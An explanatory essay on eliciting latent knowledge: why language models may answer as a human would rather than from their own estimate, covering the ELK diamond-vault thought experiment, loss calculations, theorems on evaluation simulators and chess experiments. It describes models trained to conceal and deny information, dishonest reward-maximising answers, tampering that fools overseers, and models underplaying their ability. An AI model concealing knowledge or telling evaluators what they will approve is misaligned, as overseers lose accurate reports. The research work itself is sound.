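# Why directly asking a language model for the best action may return what a human would say instead of what it knows

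## What it means for a model to answer as a person would

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts human writing well, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use these models to make decisions or get advice on them, such as which treatment to try, which chess move to play, or whether a software change is safe. The simplest way to get a decision is to put the observations into the prompt (the text that the model receives), say what counts as a good outcome, and ask for the best action.

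Most of what a language model learns from comes from people, who wrote the text, supplied the sample answers and gave the ratings. When asked for the best action, the model may therefore give the answer a person would, even if it has information that supports a better one. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have discussed this possibility since at least 2020.

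### Asking for the best action

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the method in nearly pure form. The prompt gives the facts of a case, names an event, and offers two actions, ACT and HOLD. A correct decision earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing. The prompt also gives the relative size of the rewards for a correct ACT and a correct HOLD. The model must return a probability and a decision.

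Suppose ACT is correct if an event happens and HOLD is correct if it does not, and let p be the probability of the event. ACT has an expected reward of p × R(ACT) and HOLD has an expected reward of (1 − p) × R(HOLD), so ACT is better whenever p exceeds R(HOLD) / (R(ACT) + R(HOLD)). If a correct ACT earns three times as much as a correct HOLD, the threshold is one quarter. With those rewards, a model that puts p at 40 percent and then returns HOLD has given inconsistent answers, and anyone can see this without knowing whether the event happened.

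For longer tasks, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) defines a "decision state": the goal, the actions so far and their results, the rules, and a full list of the actions the model may take next. The experimenters compute the correct actions only from information that the model also has. Otherwise, they might judge a decision with hindsight and wrongly conclude that the model held back a better answer when its observations did not support one.

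A user who asks for the "best" action means the best one as far as the model can tell, but how the model responds to that word depends on its training.

### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict a large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training reduces an error score called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. To get a reply from one, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives it a conversation followed by the next speaker's label, and cuts off the output where another turn begins. If the document is a forum thread about a rash, the most likely continuation is what someone on the forum would have written.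 *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) argues that questions are a poor way to find out what a base model knows, since answering them was never its main objective. But the training text also contains laboratory results, prices and match scores, and predicting those takes information about the world as well as about people's opinions of it, so a model can come to know more than the people it imitates.

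Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it often starts with example answers. People write good replies to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. It now learns to predict specifically what a careful answerer would write. If doctors write the examples, the model learns to produce doctors' answers, and the loss doesn't measure whether those answers are right.

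A human approval reward is applied to answers that the model itself produces. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer usually trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted approval. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) discusses an early example, a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries beat the posters' own, so training on approval can make a model better than its human examples. In Cotra's reading, the summaries still did not really go beyond what the human raters could evaluate, so the model was limited by what people could recognise as good rather than by what they could write. Pushing too hard towards the predicted ratings produced repetitive and offensive summaries.

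When a reward can be checked automatically, the score does not depend on human opinion. For example, tests can score a program, and a proof checker can verify a proof. Cotra's example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which trained on wins and losses and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Most advice cannot be checked this way. A patient takes one treatment, the result arrives months later, and nobody observes what the other treatment would have done. Cotra calls tasks without an adequate automatic score "fuzzy".

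A released assistant has often been trained with a mixture of methods, and an outsider can usually say little more than that it was trained beyond the base stage. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which compares models' answers to psychological questionnaires, labels research models by training stage (base, example answers, human preferences, checkable rewards) but groups released assistants under a single label, "Post".

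### One patient, two treatments

Cotra's example was health advice. GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she suspected that it could give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it tended to imitate a random internet user. She asked how to get the best advice the model could give, and how people who understood less medicine than the model could tell whether they had got it. GPT-3 is long out of date, but her example still works if we replace the strangers with doctors.

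The figures in this example are invented. A patient has a recurring infection and a sixty-page medical record. The user gives a model the whole record, says the goal is full recovery within ninety days, and asks whether treatment A or treatment B is better. Across all patients, A works for 70 percent and B for 60 percent. Of 100 doctors who read this record, 85 would choose A. But three blood values on three different pages, each unremarkable alone, form a pattern that makes B the better treatment for this patient. The model estimates a 50 percent chance of recovery with A and 75 percent with B. All 85 doctors who would choose A miss the pattern, and the other 15 would choose B out of habit.

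A *human simulator* is a model, or a rule that a model has learned, that answers with what a person would say given what that person can see. A *direct reporter* answers from its own best estimate. For this patient, the human simulator answers A and the direct reporter answers B, which gives a chance of recovery 25 percentage points higher.

Suppose the pattern turns up in 2 records out of 100, and A is the right choice in the other 98. Both rules lead to A on those 98, so a hospital that tested the model on ordinary patients would see almost only good answers, whichever rule the model used. The remaining two are *discriminating cases*, questions on which the human answer differs from the model's better-informed answer, so the reply shows which rule the model used.

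Even then, one reply is weak evidence. A simulator that copies the spread of human answers, rather than only the most common one, would say B about 15 times in 100, because 15 of the 100 doctors would. An experimenter has to ask the question many times or read the probabilities that the model gives to A and B.

It also matters which person the model simulates. The reply of a stranger on a forum will differ from a family doctor's, and a panel of specialists with a free week might find the pattern. So a prompt that opens with "you are a leading specialist" can improve the advice without turning a human simulator into a direct reporter. It may only have changed the human. (A model that repeats whatever opinion the user has voiced is a near relative.)

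### What "knows" can mean

A model can "know" that B is better in the limited sense that the information shows up somewhere other than its answer. A different prompt might bring it out, such as asking how many of 100 patients with this exact record would recover. So might a different task, such as sorting patients for a clinical trial. The model might continue the record after treatment A with the blood values of someone who is not getting better. Or the information might be in the activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the record, where a small trained classifier called a probe could detect it. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model demonstrably uses or encodes somewhere but may not put into its answer.

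In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) rely on signs instead of a formal definition. The question should be about something concrete in the world, the two candidate answers should be far apart, and the model should understand the words. Some feature of the model's computation should also track the fact in question, and this should improve the model's predictions. For them, the most convincing case is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers that the event did not occur. The continued medical record is an example.

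Others have tried to define a model's knowledge in measurable terms. *Inside-Out* (2025) says that a model has hidden knowledge if some function of its internal computation ranks answers more accurately than any function of its output probabilities can. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* defines "implicit knowledge" more broadly, as every question that an algorithm with a fixed computing budget could answer from the model's probabilities. The budget has to be limited because an algorithm with enough computation could work out the answers itself. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosophical notion of tacit knowledge and looks for internal representations that help to explain how the model behaves. If researchers found one, they could overwrite it and see whether the behaviour changed, which would rule out a pattern that merely correlates with the truth.

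*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) holds that the gap between what a model knows and what it answers is now an empirical matter. It cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that internal signals can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. These findings suggest that some of what a model knows doesn't reach its answer. They don't show that the model predicted a human's answer instead, because a model can also make mistakes that a person would not.

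### Ignorance and concealment

Two other models would also answer A. One never learned the pattern, so it has no better estimate to report, while the other has a better estimate but withholds it.

It is easy to train a model to conceal what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information in their work but deny having it when asked. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's sex when asked directly. The most effective way to elicit the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. A human simulator gives the answer a person would give, so it needs no secret and tells the truth whenever that person would.

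The invented patient shows how the four possibilities differ. In the middle column, someone has marked the three blood values on page one and explained what they mean, so any doctor would now choose B. In the last column, the model continues the record a hundred times from the day the patient starts treatment A.

| Rule at work | Best action, record as it stands | Best action, pattern explained | Recoveries in 100 continuations after A |
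|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reporter | B | B | about 50 |
| Human simulator | A | B | about 50 |
| Ignorant model | A | B, if it can follow the explanation | about 70 |
| Concealing model | A | A, or an evasive reply | about 50, unless the concealment extends to this task |

Only the continuations of the patient's record distinguish the human simulator from the ignorant model. Blood values depend on the patient's body, not the doctor's opinion, so a model has to predict them correctly to imitate the record well. Asking for the doctor's forecast would not have distinguished the two models, because a human simulator can simulate forecasts too.

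### Where the idea comes from

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check those predictions. The model may predict well because it represents in detail what Alice is thinking, but it does not automatically describe her thoughts, and nobody can check a statement about them. If a developer trains the model to describe her thoughts, it might learn to put what it represents into words, or it might learn to work out which answer will most please the person training it and give that instead.

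In 2021 Christiano described the "naive training strategy", in which a developer trains a model on questions that people can answer reliably and hopes it will also answer honestly where people cannot check. He called the hoped-for result the intended policy. The instrumental policy answers well only because good answers happen to lower the loss. Its answers therefore depend on what the loss measures. When people supply the labels, it amounts to a human simulator. When the judge is something else, such as a weaker model, "evaluation simulator" is a better name.

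The term "human simulator" dates from December 2021, when Christiano and colleagues used it in a thought experiment about a diamond, a vault and a camera. They called the other rule the "direct translator", which this account calls the direct reporter. The direct translator gives the answer a person should believe, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the camera footage. The word "translator" fits how their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described the core difficulty when it announced their report, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

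### Four tests

The most direct test is to ask the model about cases where the answer a person would give differs from the better answer. Someone has to know the better answer independently, which is why chess, with its strong engines, is a convenient subject. For medicine or law, Cotra proposed "sandwiching", in which people less capable than the model train it, and researchers then check whether the result matches the judgement of people more capable than the model. If the model repeatedly makes human mistakes on such cases even though it had the information to do better, that suggests it is a human simulator.

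An experimenter can also change evidence that people cannot read. In the medical case, the experimenter would alter the three blood values so that the pattern disappears, but keep everything a doctor would notice the same. The direct reporter would then change its answer from B to A, while the human simulator would answer A both times. If the answer changes, the hidden evidence must have affected it. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because a model that doesn't know the pattern would also give the same answer both times.

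Another test changes the described author or reader but keeps the facts fixed. A direct reporter should give the same advice whether the page appears to come from a village surgery or a university hospital, while a human simulator's advice should change with the setting. Explicitly telling the model to imitate someone would spoil this test, because an obedient direct reporter would also change its answers, but those answers can still serve as a reference point. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, the model fills in a questionnaire under a neutral prompt and again under a prompt to answer as a typical human would, and the experimenters measure the gap.

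Giving a model a persona does not always lower its accuracy to that of the person it is playing. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) compares people with simulated readers of science news. The people answered 35.2 percent of the questions correctly, while a model scored 91.6 percent when it answered directly and 90.2 percent with a mixture of reader personas. The simulation came near the human figure only after the experimenters restricted its memory, added a "don't know" option and changed how they sampled its answers. The 90.2 percent score doesn't show whether the model was directly reporting what it knew, because an informed person would also have answered these questions correctly.

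The last test is whether another output of the same model contains a better estimate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) runs this test on a large scale. It takes 500 cases in each domain, such as patients, and collects 16 different outputs for each case: probabilities, plain decisions, and decisions made under stated penalties for errors, thresholds or bets. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* asks the model factual questions and asks for a decision about the same state. It keeps each answer out of the input for the other questions so that no answer can influence another.

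A model's outputs can disagree for reasons unrelated to imitating people. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 200 runs of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, through a grid of squares with walls. In three of the failures it illustrates, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway. A person who had just reported a wall would not walk into it, so human simulation explains these failures poorly. A better estimate elsewhere in the model is evidence of a human simulator only when the worse answer is also the one people would have given.

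## The theoretical argument from how models are trained

Whether training produces a human simulator or a direct reporter depends partly on which scores better. For simple training methods, you can work out on paper which one does.

### The best-scoring answer

Suppose people write word w at a certain point in a document with probability p(w), and a base model assigns that word probability q(w). The model's average loss is −Σ p(w) ln q(w), which is lowest when q equals p. The ideal base model therefore reproduces the distribution of human continuations, including the mistakes. In the example of the patient with a recurring infection, 85 of 100 doctors would write A and 15 would write B. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.42 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that assigns 0.9 to B because B is the better treatment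 has an average loss of 1.97 nats.

Statisticians call this loss a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually hold. In that sense pretraining rewards honesty, but only about the next word. If the patient's record continues with a recommendation, the model scores best by giving its honest estimate of what the doctor will write.

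Training on example answers applies the same formula to the labellers' replies, so if the labellers answer like these doctors, the optimum is again to answer A 85 percent of the time and B 15 percent. If the reward is instead human approval, and 85 of 100 judges prefer A, then A earns more approval than B on average. A model that only maximises approval therefore answers A every time, not just 85 percent of the time.

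A checkable reward of one point per recovery favours B, which earns 0.75 points on average compared with 0.50 for A. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of reward with a football referee. An infallible video review checks every offside call, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. He does best by calling whatever he thinks most likely. The paper defines an answer as truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the speaker's best guess, so a referee whose linesman misled him can be honest without being truthful. It also proves that the two coincide for a model with enough information and ability. If developers could check every answer, rewarding true answers would be enough to reward honest ones.

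### What human errors do to the score

For most questions, developers have only human labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose people answer five out of 100 two-choice questions incorrectly. The direct reporter can answer all 100 correctly. The human simulator can predict which five questions people will get wrong, because these are *shared errors*, mistakes that most people make in the same way.

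The simulator predicts every label with 0.99 confidence and is right each time, so it loses −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats a question. If the reporter puts 0.99 on the truth, it loses 4.6 nats on each of the five wrong labels, and its average loss is 0.24. Its best fixed confidence is 0.95, at which it loses 0.051 nats on each of the 95 correct labels and 3.0 on each of the five wrong ones, an average of about 0.199. That is 0.188 nats a question more than the simulator loses, or almost 19 nats over 100 questions, so the simulator gives the full set of labels a probability about 150 million times higher than the reporter does.

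If people instead make their five errors by accident, no rule can predict them, so the simulator also has to hedge at 0.95 and loses its advantage. If people make no errors, both rules can use 0.99 and they tie.

In an intermediate case, the simulator can only narrow the five errors down to a set of 20 confusing questions. It then assigns probability 0.75 to the correct label on those 20 and 0.99 on the other 80.

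| Human errors in 100 labels | Simulator's average loss | Reporter's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five, fully predictable | 0.010 | 0.199 |
| Five, somewhere among 20 known questions | 0.121 | 0.199 |
| Five, random | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| None | 0.010 | 0.010 |

In the in-between case, the correct label is still the most likely one for every question. Training favours the simulator, but a user who asked both models for a single answer would see no difference between them. Copying errors changes the model's answer only when the errors are predictable enough to make a wrong label more likely than the correct one.

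The arithmetic compares two pure rules, but a real network can mix them. It could answer 95 questions from its own estimate and copy the human answer on the other five. For a user who asks one of those five, the network acts as a human simulator. Correcting the labels would remove the simulator's advantage without giving the reporter one.

### The diamond in the vault

The thought experiment that gave the human simulator its name starts from this tie. Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. A predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters have to judge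 them by the footage. One sequence might block the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted footage would look perfect whether or not the diamond was still there.

To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the screen in some form. The developers therefore add an answering part, which reads the predictor's internal computation and takes questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it only on scenes in which people are sure of the answer. A weak AI operates the vault in these scenes, and anyone can see when it tampers with a sensor.

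Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and carry probabilities. The predictor sets the variables for the early footage and the actions to their known values. It then calculates the probability of each value of every other variable, such as the voltage on a wire or the position of the screen, and uses the result to predict the later footage.

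The person labeling the scene also has a network, with variables such as where the diamond is and whether a robber is present. They see the early footage, the actions and the later footage, infer the other variables, and answer using the ones the question is about.

The direct reporter fills in the person's network from the predictor's variables. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. To set the person's variable for the diamond's location, the direct reporter searches these points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the early footage, the actions and the predicted footage, and infers what the person would infer from them.

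| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct reporter: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief fails | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that nobody could detect | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The training scenes are all like the first two rows, so the two rules have the same loss.

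A model trained on labels from someone who knows more than the raters can still learn to simulate a person, though a more thorough one. Christiano and colleagues consider a trusted operator who tries to fool other people and then labels the scene using knowledge of the trick. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, and so will a rule that copies this observer. But a rule that reasons like the observer and checks all 100 gets every label right. That rule still fails when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

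### Which rule is easier to learn

When two rules score equally well, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. The human simulator seems at first to be more complex, because it has to contain the person's whole network and a way of reasoning with it, while the direct reporter needs only a translation for each concept. A developer could try to favor the direct reporter by adding a penalty for complexity to the loss.

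Christiano and colleagues object that the person's network has a fixed size, while the translation can grow with no obvious limit. If the predictor represents solid objects, counting the people in a room is easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, each further layer makes the translation longer, until the translation takes more to specify than the person's network.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computing time. Even for a simple question, the simulator must work out everything a person would infer from the footage, whereas the direct reporter can look up results that the predictor has already computed, a saving that may grow as the predictor gets larger. But if the training questions need only easy human inferences, simulation takes less computation than a translation that draws on ten trillion variables. They leave open whether a cleverly chosen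 set of harder questions could give the direct reporter a lasting advantage.

However, pretraining has already taught a language model to predict what people write, and a human simulator can reuse this ability. A direct reporter needs a way to translate the model's own estimate into words, and training has to develop it if the model's concepts differ from ours.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* examines this with two short programs. Both compute a model of the world from the input and deduce statements from that model. The honest program turns the question into a logical statement, finds the answer among its deductions and translates it into English. The mimicry program looks for a deduction about what a person would say if asked the question, and prints that. On its own, the mimicry program is much shorter because it can treat the question as a string of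 characters without interpreting it.

But the world model already includes people who understand English, so the honest program can get much of its knowledge of language from that model. Let K(honest | W) be the number of bits needed to specify the honest step once the world model W exists, and K(mimic | W) the same for the mimicry step. The honest program is at no disadvantage if K(honest | W) ≤ K(mimic | W), which the post describes as very plausible. It would still need some further advantage to be selected over the mimicry program.

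The post also describes two ways this could fail. The world model might represent people neuron by neuron, in which case it would contain no readable knowledge of language for an honest program to reuse. Or it might represent how people reason in words, including their biases. An honest program that reused this representation would copy the biases along with the vocabulary and give the same answers as the mimicry program.

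These arguments are about idealised programs, so we can't use them to predict what training will do to a particular network. But they weaken both the common intuition that honesty must be the simpler rule and the equally hasty conclusion that a model trained to predict people must keep predicting them.

### Rewarding varied answers

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training produce the direct reporter instead of the human simulator, and received 197 proposals. One group of proposals started from two worlds with identical footage. In the first the diamond is safe, and in the second someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator answers "yes, still there" in both worlds, but the direct reporter answers "no" in the second. So a developer might reward the answering part for giving answers that vary more with the predictor's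 internal state.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The answering part can use the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a computer generates random choices. Suppose a person who saw the footage would estimate a 2 percent chance of theft. The answering part takes some irrelevant digits from the predictor's state and answers "no" for 2 percent of their possible values. Its answers vary between worlds with identical footage, but a "no" is just as likely when the diamond is safe as when it is gone. Training does not penalise this trick, because people are sure of the answer in the training scenes and so there is nothing to randomise.

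The counterexample also affects the test of changing the patient's three blood values, because the model's recommendation may change merely because the values act as a random seed. The experimenter has to repeat the test on many patients and check that the recommendation moves towards the better treatment more often than it would by chance.

### Two theorems

Friedl and colleagues turn the informal argument into mathematics. Let x be everything the model sees, Y the true answer, E the evaluator's answer and D the model's answer. The training reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator need not be a person, so the human simulator becomes the evaluation simulator. Writing argmax for the value of y that makes a probability largest, the two rules are:

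- honest answer: D = argmax P(Y = y | x)
- evaluation simulator's answer: D = argmax P(E = y | x)

The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, somewhere in training, the model's best guess about the evaluator's judgment differs from its best guess about the truth. A model is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The proof is that when the model's best guess differs from the evaluator's, matching the evaluator earns the most reward, so a model that maximises reward gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own.

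Their example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers approve code with a certain overflow bug 80 percent of the time. For this code, the answer "correct" earns 0.8 on average and "incorrect" earns 0.2. A model that recognises the bug and maximises its score answers "correct".

Theorem 5.2 concerns labels without such mistakes. Let S be the set of situations available for training. Suppose the answer the evaluator is most likely to give is also the answer most likely to be true everywhere in S, but not in some situation σ outside S. If the training method is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

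Suppose now that the engineer labels every training snippet correctly. A reward for matching the truth then favours the same answers as a reward for matching the engineer, so the honest model and the simulator both have perfect training records. If someone later submits code with a flaw too subtle for any engineer to find, the honest model answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct".

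The theorems match the table of losses fairly closely. Theorem 5.1 covers the row for fully predictable errors. Theorem 5.2 covers the other three rows, because in its proof an evaluator counts as error-free if the most likely label is the true one, even if the evaluator sometimes makes random errors.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the word "indifferent". The paper defines a training method as indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The conclusion that it may output the simulator follows almost directly from that premise. The proof also shows that perfect labels do not rule the simulator out, but it does not establish how likely the simulator is. The theorem would still hold if training produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000.

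Real training probably favours some rules over others, because it starts from a pretrained network and changes it in small steps. If someone showed that these tendencies always lead to honesty, the theorem would not apply to real training. The arguments about how much computation each rule takes are attempts to find out whether the tendencies favour honesty. The theorem also covers only feedback that depends on the model's behaviour alone. Two models that give identical answers can compute them differently, so a training signal based on activations might distinguish them.

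Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the world it describes share one set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This sets aside the problem of translating a description of atoms into one of people in a room. The assumption makes Theorem 5.2 more worrying, since the simulator remains possible even when no translation is needed. But the definition of honesty also depends heavily on this assumption. If nothing in the model corresponds to what the question is about, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

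Theorem 5.1's conclusion is definite, but it applies only to models that get the maximum reward. In the overflow example, the honest answer earns 0.6 points less each time the bug appears. If the bug appears once in 1,000 snippets, honesty lowers the average reward by 0.0006 points per snippet, so a slightly imperfect training run could easily leave a model honest. The definition of honesty is also strict enough that a model would count as dishonest if it copied the engineers on this one bug and reported its own estimate everywhere else.

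Theorem 5.1 also covers only answers that affect nothing except the reward, but advice can have other effects. A recommended treatment, for example, affects the patient. The theorem's reasoning still seems to apply when the judge scores the recommendation before anyone acts on it, but the proof does not cover cases where the action changes the world before the scoring.

### The case for optimism

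Optimists expect that under the naive training strategy, a model trained on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the model must understand the situation to make its predictions, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

The training loss gives optimists some support, because accidental errors do not favour the simulator. Different labellers make different mistakes, and across thousands of subjects the truth is what their answers have in common. "Answer correctly" is one rule for every subject, while the simulator needs the same knowledge and must also learn where people go wrong. Learning each error uses some of the network's capacity, and this reduces the loss enough to be worthwhile only if the error appears often enough in training.

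Optimists can also point out that a language model learns from human text, so it may well represent doctors, diamonds and bugs roughly as we do. Translating its knowledge into our terms would then be simple, and the example of a predictor that represents the world as atoms would have little relevance. Gradual training may also favour whichever rule forms first. If early rewards for correct answers teach the model to reply with its own estimate, a few wrong labels later need not change that.

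Finally, the vault and similar examples are worst cases by design. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one possible world in which it fails, however unlikely. They did not conclude that the problem was hopeless, and the report gives Christiano's estimate as perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method works even in the worst case.

Pessimists have replies to most of this. A model may need little extra information to reproduce human errors, because a single popular misconception can explain wrong answers to hundreds of questions, and pretraining has already taught the model the popular misconceptions. Models' concepts may also become less like people's as models become more capable than people. Christiano and colleagues note that researchers recognise only some of the computation inside language models. They argue for focusing on worst cases because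 clear warnings may come too late, which is a good reason to prepare for a bad outcome but doesn't make it more likely.

The argument about early training is harder to answer by reasoning alone. It depends on how many wrong labels there are, when they appear in training and how consistent they are, all of which an experimenter can vary.

Shared errors seem to give the pessimists their strongest argument, because the simulator scores better where those errors occur. The arguments about how much work each rule takes are closer to even, since the honest rule can also reuse the model's knowledge of people. None of these arguments requires one rule to win everywhere. A model might report its own estimate about code, where failed tests have corrected it many times, and simulate doctors about treatments, where it has mostly seen opinions. It could also answer better than any single teacher by combining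 what many people know, without reporting anything that people could not have worked out.

### Treating human statements as evidence

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a different kind of training. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system's task would be to explain human behaviour, including what people write, instead of imitating it.

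LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to pursue this research, illustrates the idea with two sentences in *The Scientist AI*. "Newton has an apple" is a claim about the world, and "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666" is a record of what someone said. Ordinary pretraining treats both as text to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the new system would instead learn to estimate whether a statement is true.

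*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal version of this argument. Their method stores most ordinary text as *communication acts*, with the source and date attached. It reserves plain factual sentences for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system must estimate. A medical note would enter the data as "this doctor wrote that A is better". Whether A is better for this patient would be a separate true-or-false variable that nobody has observed.

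The system starts from a prior P₀, its probabilities before seeing the data, and updates on the dataset Dₙ. For a statement y in a context x, the training target is P₀(y | x, Dₙ). If the user asks about the plain sentence "B is better for this patient", the answer should be the probability that it is true, with no reference to what a doctor would say.

This could work well for the patient with the three unusual blood values. Among patients with that pattern, 85 percent of doctors recommend A whether or not A is better. The probability of their advice is therefore 0.85 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate should depend on the blood values, not the advice. But the system can discover that these doctors miss the pattern only if the data include what happened to such patients, because the doctors' opinions alone would give it no reason to think they were wrong.

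Friedl and colleagues remark that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI, and their code example shows how. Suppose that every measured fact about code in the dataset concerns a bug that engineers can find. A predictor could learn that "this code is correct" means that the code works, or that a good engineer would find no fault with it. Both meanings fit all of the data, but they give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Writing the sentence without attributing it to a speaker does not determine which meaning the predictor has learned.

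Bengio and colleagues recognise the difficulty, and require the broader pattern of evidence to determine what a factual sentence means. Their best answer to the theorem is that their training would distinguish between the two predictors, because the prior and the data together define a single target that at most one of them can match. The prior and the number of relevant measured results determine whether that one is the predictor for which "correct" means that the code works. Such results are easier to get for code than for medicine, because anyone can run a program and record the result as a fact.

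Even if everything worked, the system would be honest only about its own estimate, which could still be wrong. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims only a partial solution, in which the system might withhold some of what it knows but its confident answers would deserve trust. The formal version gives requirements for an algorithm that sorts raw text into facts and communication acts, but does not yet provide the algorithm.

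## Chess experiments, where the best move can be checked

Chess is convenient for testing whether a model has a better answer than the one it gives. The website Lichess has published billions of games, so a model can learn from human moves alone. An engine, a program that searches through possible continuations, can find a near-best move in almost any position. Players also have ratings, so an experimenter can ask what a player of a particular strength would do. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommended the game because its rules are simple and deterministic and the exact position is always known.

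Chess strength is usually measured with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Ratings have a clear meaning only within one pool of opponents. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives ratings of 2,831 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and about 3,642 for the engine Stockfish, but these come from separate lists, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much stronger Stockfish is.

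In chess, a human simulator plays the move that a player in this game would probably play, while a direct reporter plays the move it estimates to be best. Training on game records rewards the human simulator. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that language models generally learn to predict the recorded moves rather than to win.

### A skill signal inside the model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The larger one has 16 layers and 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every game had reached a sequence of moves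 not found in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying memorised games.

A probe on this model's activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. Another probe classified players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the random network. The model had apparently learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict their next move.

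To find out whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations should make the model predict stronger play, and subtracting it should make the model predict weaker play. The models played matches of 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1,300 Elo. Some matches began from the normal starting position and others from boards scrambled by 20 random moves.

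| Model and starting position | Win rate, vector subtracted | Win rate, unchanged | Win rate, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| 8 layers, normal | 5.5% | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| 16 layers, scrambled | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers, scrambled | 3.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

On scrambled boards, the vector multiplied the larger model's win rate by 2.6. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like very weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 scrambled games as low-skill. The same vector is used for every position, so it cannot contain the right move for any of them. The better moves must have come from what the model had already learned, which means it had been playing below its ability to match the skill level of the earlier moves.

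A direct reporter would play its best move however bad the opening was, so this result suggests the model is a human simulator. But the vector closed only about half of the gap between scrambled and normal starts in the larger model (26.5 of 52.9 points). The rest of the gap may exist because the model plays unfamiliar positions badly. Karvonen tried several versions of the vector and reported the best result for each setting, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger.

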